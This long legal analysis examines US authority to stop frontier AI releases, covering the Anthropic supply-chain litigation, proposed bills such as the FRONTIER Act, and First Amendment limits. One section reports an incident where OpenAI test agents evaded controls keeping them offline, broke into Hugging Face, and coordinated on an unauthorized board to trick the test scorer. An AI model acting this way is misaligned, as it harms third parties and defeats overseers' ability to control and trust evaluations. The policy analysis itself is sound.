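The result depended heavily on how the majority read the word "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took it to mean skillfully controlling something, with or without a bad motive. On that reading, the law covered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to reach a deployed model did not change the result, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. The majority also accepted that a "clean break" was reasonable, since examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

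The Pentagon had claimed urgency and skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind. Katsas held that any error in skipping the earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. The majority also rejected the due process claim, reasoning that the need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards. It rejected the retaliation claim because it believed the Pentagon had acted over a contract term Anthropic had refused, not over the company's support for regulating AI.

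Henderson, who had sided with the government in the truck drivers' case, dissented. She argued that neighboring words in the definition, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to other threats. According to CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition. Anthropic therefore has no dissent to rely on in its arguments about urgency or speech.

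On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude under section 4713, even though it lost under section 3252.

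### Urgency and the late hearing

Lin required the government to show why it could not wait. The D.C. Circuit accepted a need for speed when it considered due process, but because it found harmless error, it did not have to decide whether the Pentagon had met the statute's test for urgency. That test remains largely undefined. The same judges had said in April that what counts as an urgent national security interest was a novel and difficult question, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

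The different statutes explain part of this disagreement. Section 4713 provides for a hearing afterwards in urgent cases, and Anthropic received one. Section 3252 gives the supplier no hearing, so Lin had to rely on the Constitution. Lin was also reviewing the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media, which gave Anthropic no way to respond within the government.

But the two courts seem to disagree about future versions of Claude. Lin thought the Pentagon had time for a hearing, since nothing could change until it chose to install a new version. The majority in Washington treated the Pentagon's eventual need for new versions as part of the risk. That need supports the finding of a risk, but it is a weaker reason for acting before hearing from Anthropic. The Pentagon also gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

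The harmless-error reasoning would be less useful to an agency that imposed a short hold on an AI release. Hegseth rejected Anthropic's response 11 weeks after the Pentagon sent the materials, and a short hold would have ended by then. The D.C. Circuit had rejected a harmless-error argument in *Mack Trucks*, but there EPA was still taking comments, whereas Hegseth had already considered Anthropic's response and made his decision.

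### How closely the courts examined the security claim

The D.C. Circuit, as quoted by CCIA, gave the Pentagon "more deference" on "assessments of national security". Lin also accepted that the government deserved deference, but wanted a concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage and found none.

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the statutes' definitions. In 2025 some of Claude's restrictions blocked requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. The incident proved very little under section 3252, which requires an adversary and subversion, but it helped the government's case under the majority's reading of section 4713, which treats restrictions that stop a model from working as a risk whatever the motive. The D.C.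 Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

For an emergency AI control, how the statute defines the danger could therefore matter as much as how far courts defer to the agency. If the statute covers any model that could help with a cyberattack, the agency might need only one test showing that the model can help. If the statute requires that a serious attack be likely, the agency would also need evidence about who would use the model and whether other models already offer the same help.

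### Evidence of political motive

The rulings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, because both courts considered why the Pentagon had acted and reached different conclusions. But the courts were reviewing different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which closely matched the dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and an order for contractors to drop Anthropic entirely. A disagreement over military contract terms does not explain why the Treasury Department had to stop using Claude. The breadth of these orders and the insults in the announcements made punishment a more convincing explanation.

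The D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" in a way that made the supplier's motive irrelevant under the statute, but it still considered the government's motive by asking whether it had retaliated for protected speech. The constitutional limit on such retaliation also applies to export controls, so a developer challenging something like the June letter could argue that Commerce was punishing it for speech.

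An agency can reduce this risk by having people who are not negotiating with the developer assess the danger, and by finishing the assessment before anyone announces the result. The Pentagon was a customer, so it could explain its action by saying that Anthropic had refused a term it needed. A regulator that stopped a public release would lack that explanation and would have to justify its action by the danger of the model.

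## Proposals for a power to stop a model release, 2023 to 2026

Congress has not passed a law specifically for stopping the release of a dangerous AI model. The government has relied on export controls instead, and developers have had to guess what evidence would satisfy it. Proposals for a dedicated power go back to at least 2023. The early ones were mostly based on drug regulation and would have required approval before release. The leading proposals of 2026 would let developers release models unless there is an emergency. They differ on whether the Commerce Department could stop a model by itself or would first need a judge's approval.

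### An FDA for AI

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating the most capable models before release. A model can have dangerous abilities its developer did not expect, a model already in use is hard to protect from misuse, and a model's abilities can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards and reporting requirements, and suggested that governments might also need to license frontier models.

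In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI poorly if lawmakers simply copied it. A drug is a fixed compound, but an AI product is hard to define because developers keep updating it and other companies build on it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and a harm that spreads from one system to others is difficult to measure in a trial. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that train, adapt and use a model. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could make approval more workable.

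In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) still favored approval, but they drew on aircraft certification and nuclear licensing as well as the FDA. They wanted the government to control training, the release of weights and remote access. They accepted that Congress would have to pass a new law first, and worried that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow for AI. The clinical hold suggests a partial answer, because the FDA can quickly apply a general rule that it took a long time to write.

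The idea reached the White House in spring 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". President Trump's June order rejected mandatory licensing. Even the draft he withdrew in May, hours before a planned signing, would have kept the review voluntary, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

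The article concedes that a model is harder to test than a drug because its behavior depends on how people adapt it, what they ask it and what other systems it can reach. But it argues that mandatory review could work for cybersecurity, where testers can check whether a model exploits a real flaw. This is a good argument about measuring ability, but it doesn't settle how much ability is too much, which was the main question in the dispute over Fable.

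### Earlier bills

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted model legislation to create a federal agency that would regulate AI. According to the blogger Mowshowitz in *RTFB*, the agency would have had emergency powers against imminent threats.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act came closer to mandatory review. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would have set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and banned developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part and gave the department the information it requested. A developer that violated the ban would have owed at least $1 million a day. However, the bill set no standard that a model had to meet in the tests, so a developer that complied could still release a model that did badly. The department would have used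 what it learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress.

As Rozenshtein describes it, the Remote Access Security Act would extend export jurisdiction to remote use from abroad. That would settle one of the legal questions about the June letter to Anthropic, but Commerce would still need to place the model under export controls. The bill could keep a model from Americans only indirectly, as when Anthropic could not tell which users were American. It would strengthen the government's power without adding an end date or a hearing.

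### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress in autumn 2026 was the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. More than 200 state legislators objected that the draft would override too many state laws, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. The sponsors cut it down. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but he called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

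Most of the bill concerns disclosure and outside checks. The largest developers would have to hire an evaluator, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. King likes this because evaluators could update their methods without waiting for Congress. Developers would not need approval for individual models.

Under the emergency power in Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, including cyber weapons; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful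 human oversight; or evading control.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be near but the harm apparently does not. A model already on sale could present a foreseeable risk today even if nobody expected an attack for a year. This definition would suit a hold on releasing weights, where the harm may come long after the release, but it also gives the Secretary more discretion than the word "imminent" suggests.

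The bill is unclear about a dispute like the one over Fable. Help with a weapon counts only if the help is "not publicly available", which would favor a developer that could show other public models giving the same help. But a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only when the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's tests on eight other models might therefore have helped it under the first clause but not the second.

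### How a FRONTIER order would work

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination instead of a full finding. The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to respond and to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip these steps by explaining in writing why the danger left no time for them, but would then have to promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

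A developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. The provisional order would end seven days after the decision or 45 days after the order began, whichever came first. A developer that asked on the first day would no longer be restricted by about day 38, unless the Secretary had issued a final order.

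These deadlines would bind the government more effectively than those for clinical holds, because a hold continues if FDA answers late. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who missed the hearing deadline could not issue a final order, and the provisional one would expire. The Secretary also could not impose a second provisional order on similar activity without materially different facts, which would prevent renewals like those the Supreme Court stopped in *Sloan*.

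A final order would give the developer protections that Anthropic did not have in June. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times but would have to make a new finding on current facts each time. The order would have to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state the conditions for lifting it, and identify any correction that could remove the danger. If the developer applied to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

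The bill would also let the Secretary issue partial orders that block particular users or uses, or that make a release depend on specified safeguards. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not easily avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

Court review of provisional orders is the bill's weakest protection. A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final order, unless it claimed that the emergency power, or the Secretary's authority or position under the Act, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a judge might never hear an ordinary claim that it was arbitrary. A restriction as short as the one on Anthropic in June could begin and end before the Secretary had to decide the hearing.

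The federal district court in Washington would review final orders under the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious standard, and would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit. The order would remain in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. Violating any emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed on that ground by any other means. The provision seems aimed at improvised measures like the June letter, but Commerce could again cite a risk of use by foreign military intelligence services and argue that the provision doesn't apply because this is a different ground.

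Commerce might also learn about a dangerous model too late. A developer could publish its safety report at the same time as the model, so the bill would not guarantee Commerce a warning comparable to FDA's 30 days. Licensed evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an evaluator. King points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research while earning no revenue, and wants meeting either threshold to be enough.

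The emergency power itself covers developers of any size, but only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, the most efficiently trained ones would fall outside the law. King proposes letting the threshold move in both directions and adding a test based on what a model can do.

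### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block models in June 2026, a few days before Commerce shut down two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments legal authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, Amodei wanted the decision to draw on an outside assessment and to cover four areas: biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems, and automated AI research. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

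The detailed framework from Anthropic (2026) set its threshold at 10^25 training calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It covered only developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It suggested that a test based on capabilities might eventually make more sense.

A bill based on these ideas became public on October 16, when Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026) observed in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page document does not mention the company. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices.

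Under the draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court in Washington to stop a model, and the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. The casualty and damage thresholds match those in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These grounds do not include automated research, the fourth area on Amodei's list.

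Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who had found an imminent risk of mass casualties would presumably take that harm seriously anyway. The lack of deference is probably the bigger obstacle to an order, since courts normally defer to agencies on technical facts, as they did to FDA over the dog studies.

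Evaluators would matter more under this draft because Commerce would need evidence that could persuade a judge. But they could certify themselves, and developers could choose and pay them. Bullock expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators and that the draft would override state rules on the same subjects. It would also bar states from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

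### Agency first or court first

The table compares the four bills. The first two columns show the difference between an agency-first and a court-first design.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft | Risk Evaluation Act | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The statute bans deployment outside the testing program | Commerce, by requiring an export license |
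| Grounds | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | The developer has not cooperated | Export-control grounds |
| Timing | Before or after release | Before or after release | Before release | Before or after release, for users abroad |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 45 days initially | Until the developer cooperates | No fixed limit |
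| Hearing | Before the order if time allows; a fuller one within 40 days | The court case | None specified | None specified |
| Court review | Ordinary review of final orders only | A judge decides before the stop | No special provision | Very limited, under the existing export law |

Cimino defended the court-first design in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said it needed safeguards against abuse. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and said the standard of proof should not be so high that the government could never use the power.

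Mowshowitz replied that ordinary workplace and chemical hazards are a poor comparison, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be catastrophic or permanent. He wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, with a quick court challenge available. He thinks the government already does this, as it did with Fable, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

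The workplace comparison is more useful to Mowshowitz than to Cimino. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Secretary of Labor can ask a judge to stop an imminent danger at a workplace, and the judge can grant a temporary order of up to five days without notifying the employer. Mowshowitz describes this as close to acting first, with a judge as a "fig leaf". The same Act lets the Secretary issue an emergency standard without going to a judge, so Congress has used emergency powers both with and without a judge's approval for workplace safety.

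Going to court first would therefore not always be slow, because a judge can act the same day if the agency has its evidence ready. But Commerce might have only partial evidence when it most needed to act, such as one alarming test the day before a developer planned to publish its weights. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act on a preliminary determination, while a court applying Anthropic's standard would probably want more evidence. However, having to convince a judge would have forced Commerce to organize its evidence in June.

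The fear of political misuse has a real basis. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, although the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar claim. The FRONTIER Act would leave the final decision with the Secretary, a political appointee. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice, and could choose the officer who conducts the hearing. Congress would get a copy of each order within three days, which would make abuse more visible but would not put an independent person in charge of the decision.

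Anthropic's draft would formally provide that independence, but perhaps not in practice. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, Commerce could avoid the judge by sending another export letter. On this point, the FRONTIER Act would protect developers more than Anthropic's draft would.

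Concern about competition with China is a stronger objection to approval before release than to either emergency power. Approval would delay every covered model, including the harmless ones. An emergency power would delay only the models the government stopped, although developers would still have to pay for evaluations and reports. A developer might also delay a release voluntarily if it could not predict what the government would do. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would satisfy it. Published criteria could reduce such voluntary delays.

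Critics of both bills also question how much harm the bills require. Mowshowitz thinks the thresholds are too high. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The damage was probably far below $1 billion. Because the bills' test concerns future risk, an official might still have argued that similar agents could do much worse, but a judge might hesitate to infer a catastrophe from a smaller incident. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

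Anthropic has promised to rewrite the parts of its draft that would override state laws. Cimino said the company would keep discussing how the government should block models, but did not promise that it would drop the court-first design.

A third proposal may matter more than either text. Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working on it with Majority Leader John Thune, and considered it the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators had not released the text, but Cruz said it would cover catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. If the final version is that narrow, it may not apply to the hacking abilities that led Commerce to act in June.

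## Would a temporary hold on a model release be lawful?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a realistic case for examining an emergency hold. Suppose the Commerce Department reads the public findings about the break-in and decides to delay OpenAI's next release by 30 days so that government experts can test the model. Commerce could issue an interim final rule, send an export-control letter, or use a new power modeled on the clinical hold, if Congress had created one.

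### What the public findings show

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

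METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, investigated how the agents behaved from July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

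This is good evidence that a highly capable model can do serious harm without anyone telling it to, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's next release. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack, and the investigators thought GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, which Commerce would need to know about to predict whether the next model would behave the same way. OpenAI had also quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some of its most advanced training, so a judge would ask what a government hold would add.

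Commerce would at least not look slow. If it acted on August 27, the day after OpenAI and the investigators published their reports, 37 days would have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, well within the two months that the Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Missouri*.

### An interim final rule under existing law

Under the first option, Commerce would bar every developer for 30 days from releasing any model above a certain capability level. The rule would probably fail because no statute clearly lets Commerce, or any other agency, do this. Lawfare discussed this lack of authority in a May 2026 podcast with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI.

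The Defense Production Act lets the President put defense orders ahead of other orders and collect information from companies. Those powers help the government obtain things, whereas a hold would keep a product from everyone. The export statute covers only exports, and Commerce's own testing office belongs to an agency that writes technical standards and cannot punish anyone for ignoring them.

Commerce could try to stretch one of these laws, but the major questions doctrine would make that difficult. Under that doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise vast powers. EPA had argued that the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, a phrase in the Clean Air Act, could include moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court did not believe that Congress had used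 such a general phrase to let the agency restructure the energy market.

The government could argue that a 30-day pause is minor by comparison, but a judge would also consider how much power Commerce was claiming. If a general phrase about national defense let Commerce stop all frontier releases for a month, it would be hard to explain why it did not also let Commerce stop them for a year. The Court blocked OSHA's vaccination standard even though that was temporary too. The economic stakes are also high enough, since private investors put more than $100 billion into AI in 2024.

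Even if Commerce had the power, it would need good cause to skip public comment. It could point to an actual break-in, which is more specific than the general fears that most courts rejected in the sex-offender cases. A 30-day comment period would also last as long as the hold itself. However, the rule would bind every developer based on evidence about one of them. A similar mismatch between the evidence and the people covered caused problems for the rule on truck drivers' licenses. Commerce might also argue that advance notice would prompt developers to release their models early, but the public evidence shows OpenAI slowing down.

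A court would want to see tests of the models about to be released and a comparison with models already available. Commerce would also have to explain why it chose 30 days and why a narrower restriction would not work.

The rule would bind every covered developer on day 1, and at least one would probably sue and ask for a stay. A judge who found that Commerce had no statutory power to issue the rule could decide the case without studying the evidence about hacking. A court blocked Medicare's drug-price rule in 2020, 26 days after its publication, so a decision before day 30 is possible. The rule would expire by day 90 unless Commerce extended it, and an extension would have the same legal defect.

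### An export-control letter to OpenAI

An "is informed" letter would be a stronger option, because Commerce has power over exports and can use it without showing good cause. How much of the release it could stop would depend on how OpenAI planned to offer the model. Posting the weights for anyone in the world to download would send them abroad, so Commerce would have a fairly good case for requiring a license beforehand. If OpenAI kept the weights and sold access over the internet, Commerce would again have to argue that remote use is an export. Neither theory would stop OpenAI from serving customers it knew were Americans in the United States.

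The July break-in also fits poorly with the grounds that Commerce gave Anthropic in June. Section 744.22 concerns foreign military intelligence, and no foreign government directed OpenAI's agents. Commerce could plausibly argue that a spy agency would want any model that can break into a company by itself, but that is a different danger from the one that prompted the hold. Keeping a model away from foreigners would not stop it from misbehaving on an American company's computers.

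The major questions doctrine may matter less here. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. But the 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, weakened that argument. The Court held that the emergency powers statute does not authorize tariffs, though only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The legal theory behind a letter to one company would also give Commerce control over foreign access to almost any online AI service, and a judge might well want a clearer statute for power that broad.

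OpenAI could also argue that due process entitled it to a hearing before the hold. Commerce would have a better claim of urgency than the Pentagon had against Anthropic, because Commerce does not control when OpenAI launches a model. It would have a good reason to act first and hear from OpenAI later if the launch was the next morning, but a launch three weeks away would leave time for at least a written response.

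Commerce could not avoid that duty just by calling its evidence sensitive. In the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon had never shown that secrecy prevented it from warning Anthropic, and had filed its entire record on the public docket. She also distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit case, which found that hostile remarks in a set of talking points did not prove retaliation because the challenged order had a legitimate security basis. A few angry comments by officials would probably not invalidate a hold based on solid tests.

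The letter would bind OpenAI on day 1. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the customer that sued over the June letter said Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. OpenAI would have no users to cut off from an unreleased model, but its foreign employees could lose access to it. On day 30, the letter would stay in force unless Commerce had written an end date into it. On day 90, it could still be in force, and OpenAI would have the same narrow grounds to sue that Anthropic had in June.

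More likely, the company would have negotiated by then. speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, an essay drafted with Claude's help, objects to ending a hold this way. It argues that Anthropic and Commerce privately settled what Fable may say, with no published standard and no way to appeal. This is far from ordinary censorship, because Anthropic added the new filter to block a hacking technique, not an opinion. But the filter also blocks some harmless requests, and the users who lose those answers had no part in the negotiations.

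Commerce might not need to send a letter. It could ask OpenAI to let officials approve access customer by customer, as the administration did for GPT-5.6, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

Some plaintiffs have asked courts to stop AI development without any agency order. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*). In November four nonprofits sued five companies to freeze frontier development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). These plaintiffs do not need a special emergency power, but they have to show that the companies broke an existing legal duty, and doing so could take much longer than 30 days.

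### A new statute modeled on the clinical hold

After the June letter, Rozenshtein called on Congress to create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process". Suppose Congress had done so by adapting the FDA's procedure. Developers would have to send Commerce their test results 30 days before releasing a model above a published threshold. After those 30 days, they could release it unless a Commerce official had ordered a further 30-day hold on grounds listed in the statute.

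Congress has ample power over products sold across state lines, and a law that expressly covered the release of AI models would satisfy the major questions doctrine. Commerce would not need good cause for each hold, because a hold on one model would be an order rather than a rule. The department would normally have to take comments on any general rule that filled in the details, and the FDA's equivalent rule took about four years. Congress could avoid that delay by writing the first criteria into the statute, or by authorizing an interim final rule without a finding of good cause, as it did in 2015 for newly approved medicines.

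The court would review a much better record than under the other two options. The filing would cover the model that OpenAI planned to release. Commerce could ask whether that model still tried to escape its test environment, whether OpenAI's monitoring detected the attempts, and whether the safeguards missing in July would be in place for customers. If Commerce's first explanation was brief, *Vanda* suggests that a judge would let officials expand on the reasons they had at the time but not add new ones.

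On day 1, Commerce would send the order with a short explanation and the test results behind it. OpenAI would respond within a few days, and an official who had not made the original decision would hear the dispute. The hold would end on day 30 unless Commerce had shown that the danger was real. By day 90, either the model would be available or a judge would have approved a longer restriction.

Commerce might well need that longer restriction. OpenAI, which knew its own systems, took five weeks after disclosing the break-in to publish a full account. A government team starting with less information could easily have no answer by day 30.

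The filing requirement could also face a legal challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test. A confidential filing with a regulator should be easier to defend than a duty to publish, because the company does not have to tell the public anything. Congress would still be wise to require only the information Commerce needs to judge the danger.

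### Prior restraint

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle to the hold itself. If releasing a model is a form of speech, an order against releasing it is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a guide from CECC, a federal commission on China, traces this distrust to the English system that required a license for every printing press until 1695. The guide quotes the Supreme Court's rule that any system of prior restraints bears a "heavy presumption against its constitutional validity".

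National security does not automatically overcome that presumption. In 1971 the Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart, whose opinion supplied the best-known test, would have allowed a restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, however, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A hold on one AI model could also become pointless if a competitor released an equally capable one.

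The Supreme Court has allowed some systems of advance review, provided that they include certain protections. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland had convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, as the summary on Justia explains. The Court reversed the conviction because the procedure lacked adequate safeguards. The official summary in the U.S. Reports lists three:

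- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Any restraint before a court rules must only preserve the status quo, and must be as short as sound procedure allows.
- A court must reach a final decision promptly.

MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland*, an encyclopedia entry, says that every state still censoring films, except Maryland, stopped within two years of the decision. Maryland added the safeguards to its law and kept reviewing films until 1981. So advance review can last a long time if the government is willing to do the extra work the safeguards require.

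A hold on OpenAI's unreleased model would preserve the status quo, which makes it easier to defend legally than the June letter that took Fable away from people already using it. Thirty days may also be short enough to be lawful. In a 1971 case on imported photographs, the Supreme Court read a customs law to give officials 14 days to go to court and the judge 60 more to decide. Under that timetable, Commerce would have to sue about halfway through the hold.

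Some of the bills before Congress would hold up better under *Freedman* than others. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a judge before any restraint began. The FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order to last up to 45 days with no ordinary court review, and a developer could argue that *Freedman* forbids this. The hypothetical statute would also have a problem if it copied the FDA's practice of counting missing information against the company, because *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government.

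*Freedman* does not apply to every permit that affects speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit requirement for large events in parks without demanding all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the city did not consider what anyone planned to say. The city still needed clear standards and had to allow court review. Commerce would therefore want to show that it was stopping a model because of what the model can do, regardless of any ideas its output might contain.

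### Are weights or outputs speech?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects AI models. The answer could differ for a model's source code, its weights and the text it produces. Ball thinks the most important legal questions in AI now concern the First Amendment, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

Source code has the best claim to protection as speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. A Ninth Circuit panel protected an encryption program for that reason in *Bernstein* in 1999, though the court later withdrew the opinion. The Sixth Circuit took a similar view in *Junger*. Model weights are harder to defend as expression because they consist of billions or trillions of numbers that nobody reads, and they work mainly as instructions to a machine. The *Bernstein* panel left open whether machine-readable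 code deserves the same protection as source code.

Calling weights a mere machine doesn't settle the matter, because a printing press is also a machine, and licensing presses was the original prior restraint. A developer that publishes weights could argue that researchers study them and that people need them to produce and receive a great deal of speech.

The strongest case for protecting outputs is *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the policy group TechFreedom. Barthold argues that the public has a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reasons that if returning a postcard was too great a burden, the government can hardly cut people off from an AI model. Barthold also argues that developers,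 much like newspaper editors, make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, protects that kind of choice.

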